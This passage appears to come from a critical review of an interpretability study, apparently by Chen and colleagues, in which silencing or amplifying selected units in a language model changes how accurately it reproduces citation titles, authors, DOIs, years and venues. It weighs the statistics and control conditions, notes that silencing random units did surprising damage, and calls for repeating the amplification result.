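Silencing the selected units made titles and authors more accurate, made almost no difference to DOIs, and made years and venues less accurate. Each condition used about 100 references, so the gain for titles is only six or seven references. Silencing the selected units gave better results than silencing random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). This comparison may make the selected units look better than they are, because silencing random units did surprising damage. It lowered title accuracy by 16 points, though it involved at most a few hundred of the 1.77 million units, whereas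 silencing random units had almost no effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments.

Chen and colleagues consider amplification their clearest evidence, since it lowered accuracy in all five fields (p = 0.031, the smallest value a one-sided version of their test can give with five fields). But they tested random units only by silencing them, so the effect of multiplying random units by four is unknown. Amplifying the title units also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which suggests general damage. Amplifying the 30 DOI units, by contrast, lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 points and raised accuracy in each of the other four fields by between 4 and 12 points. General damage would not produce this pattern, though the result needs repeating with more references and in other models.
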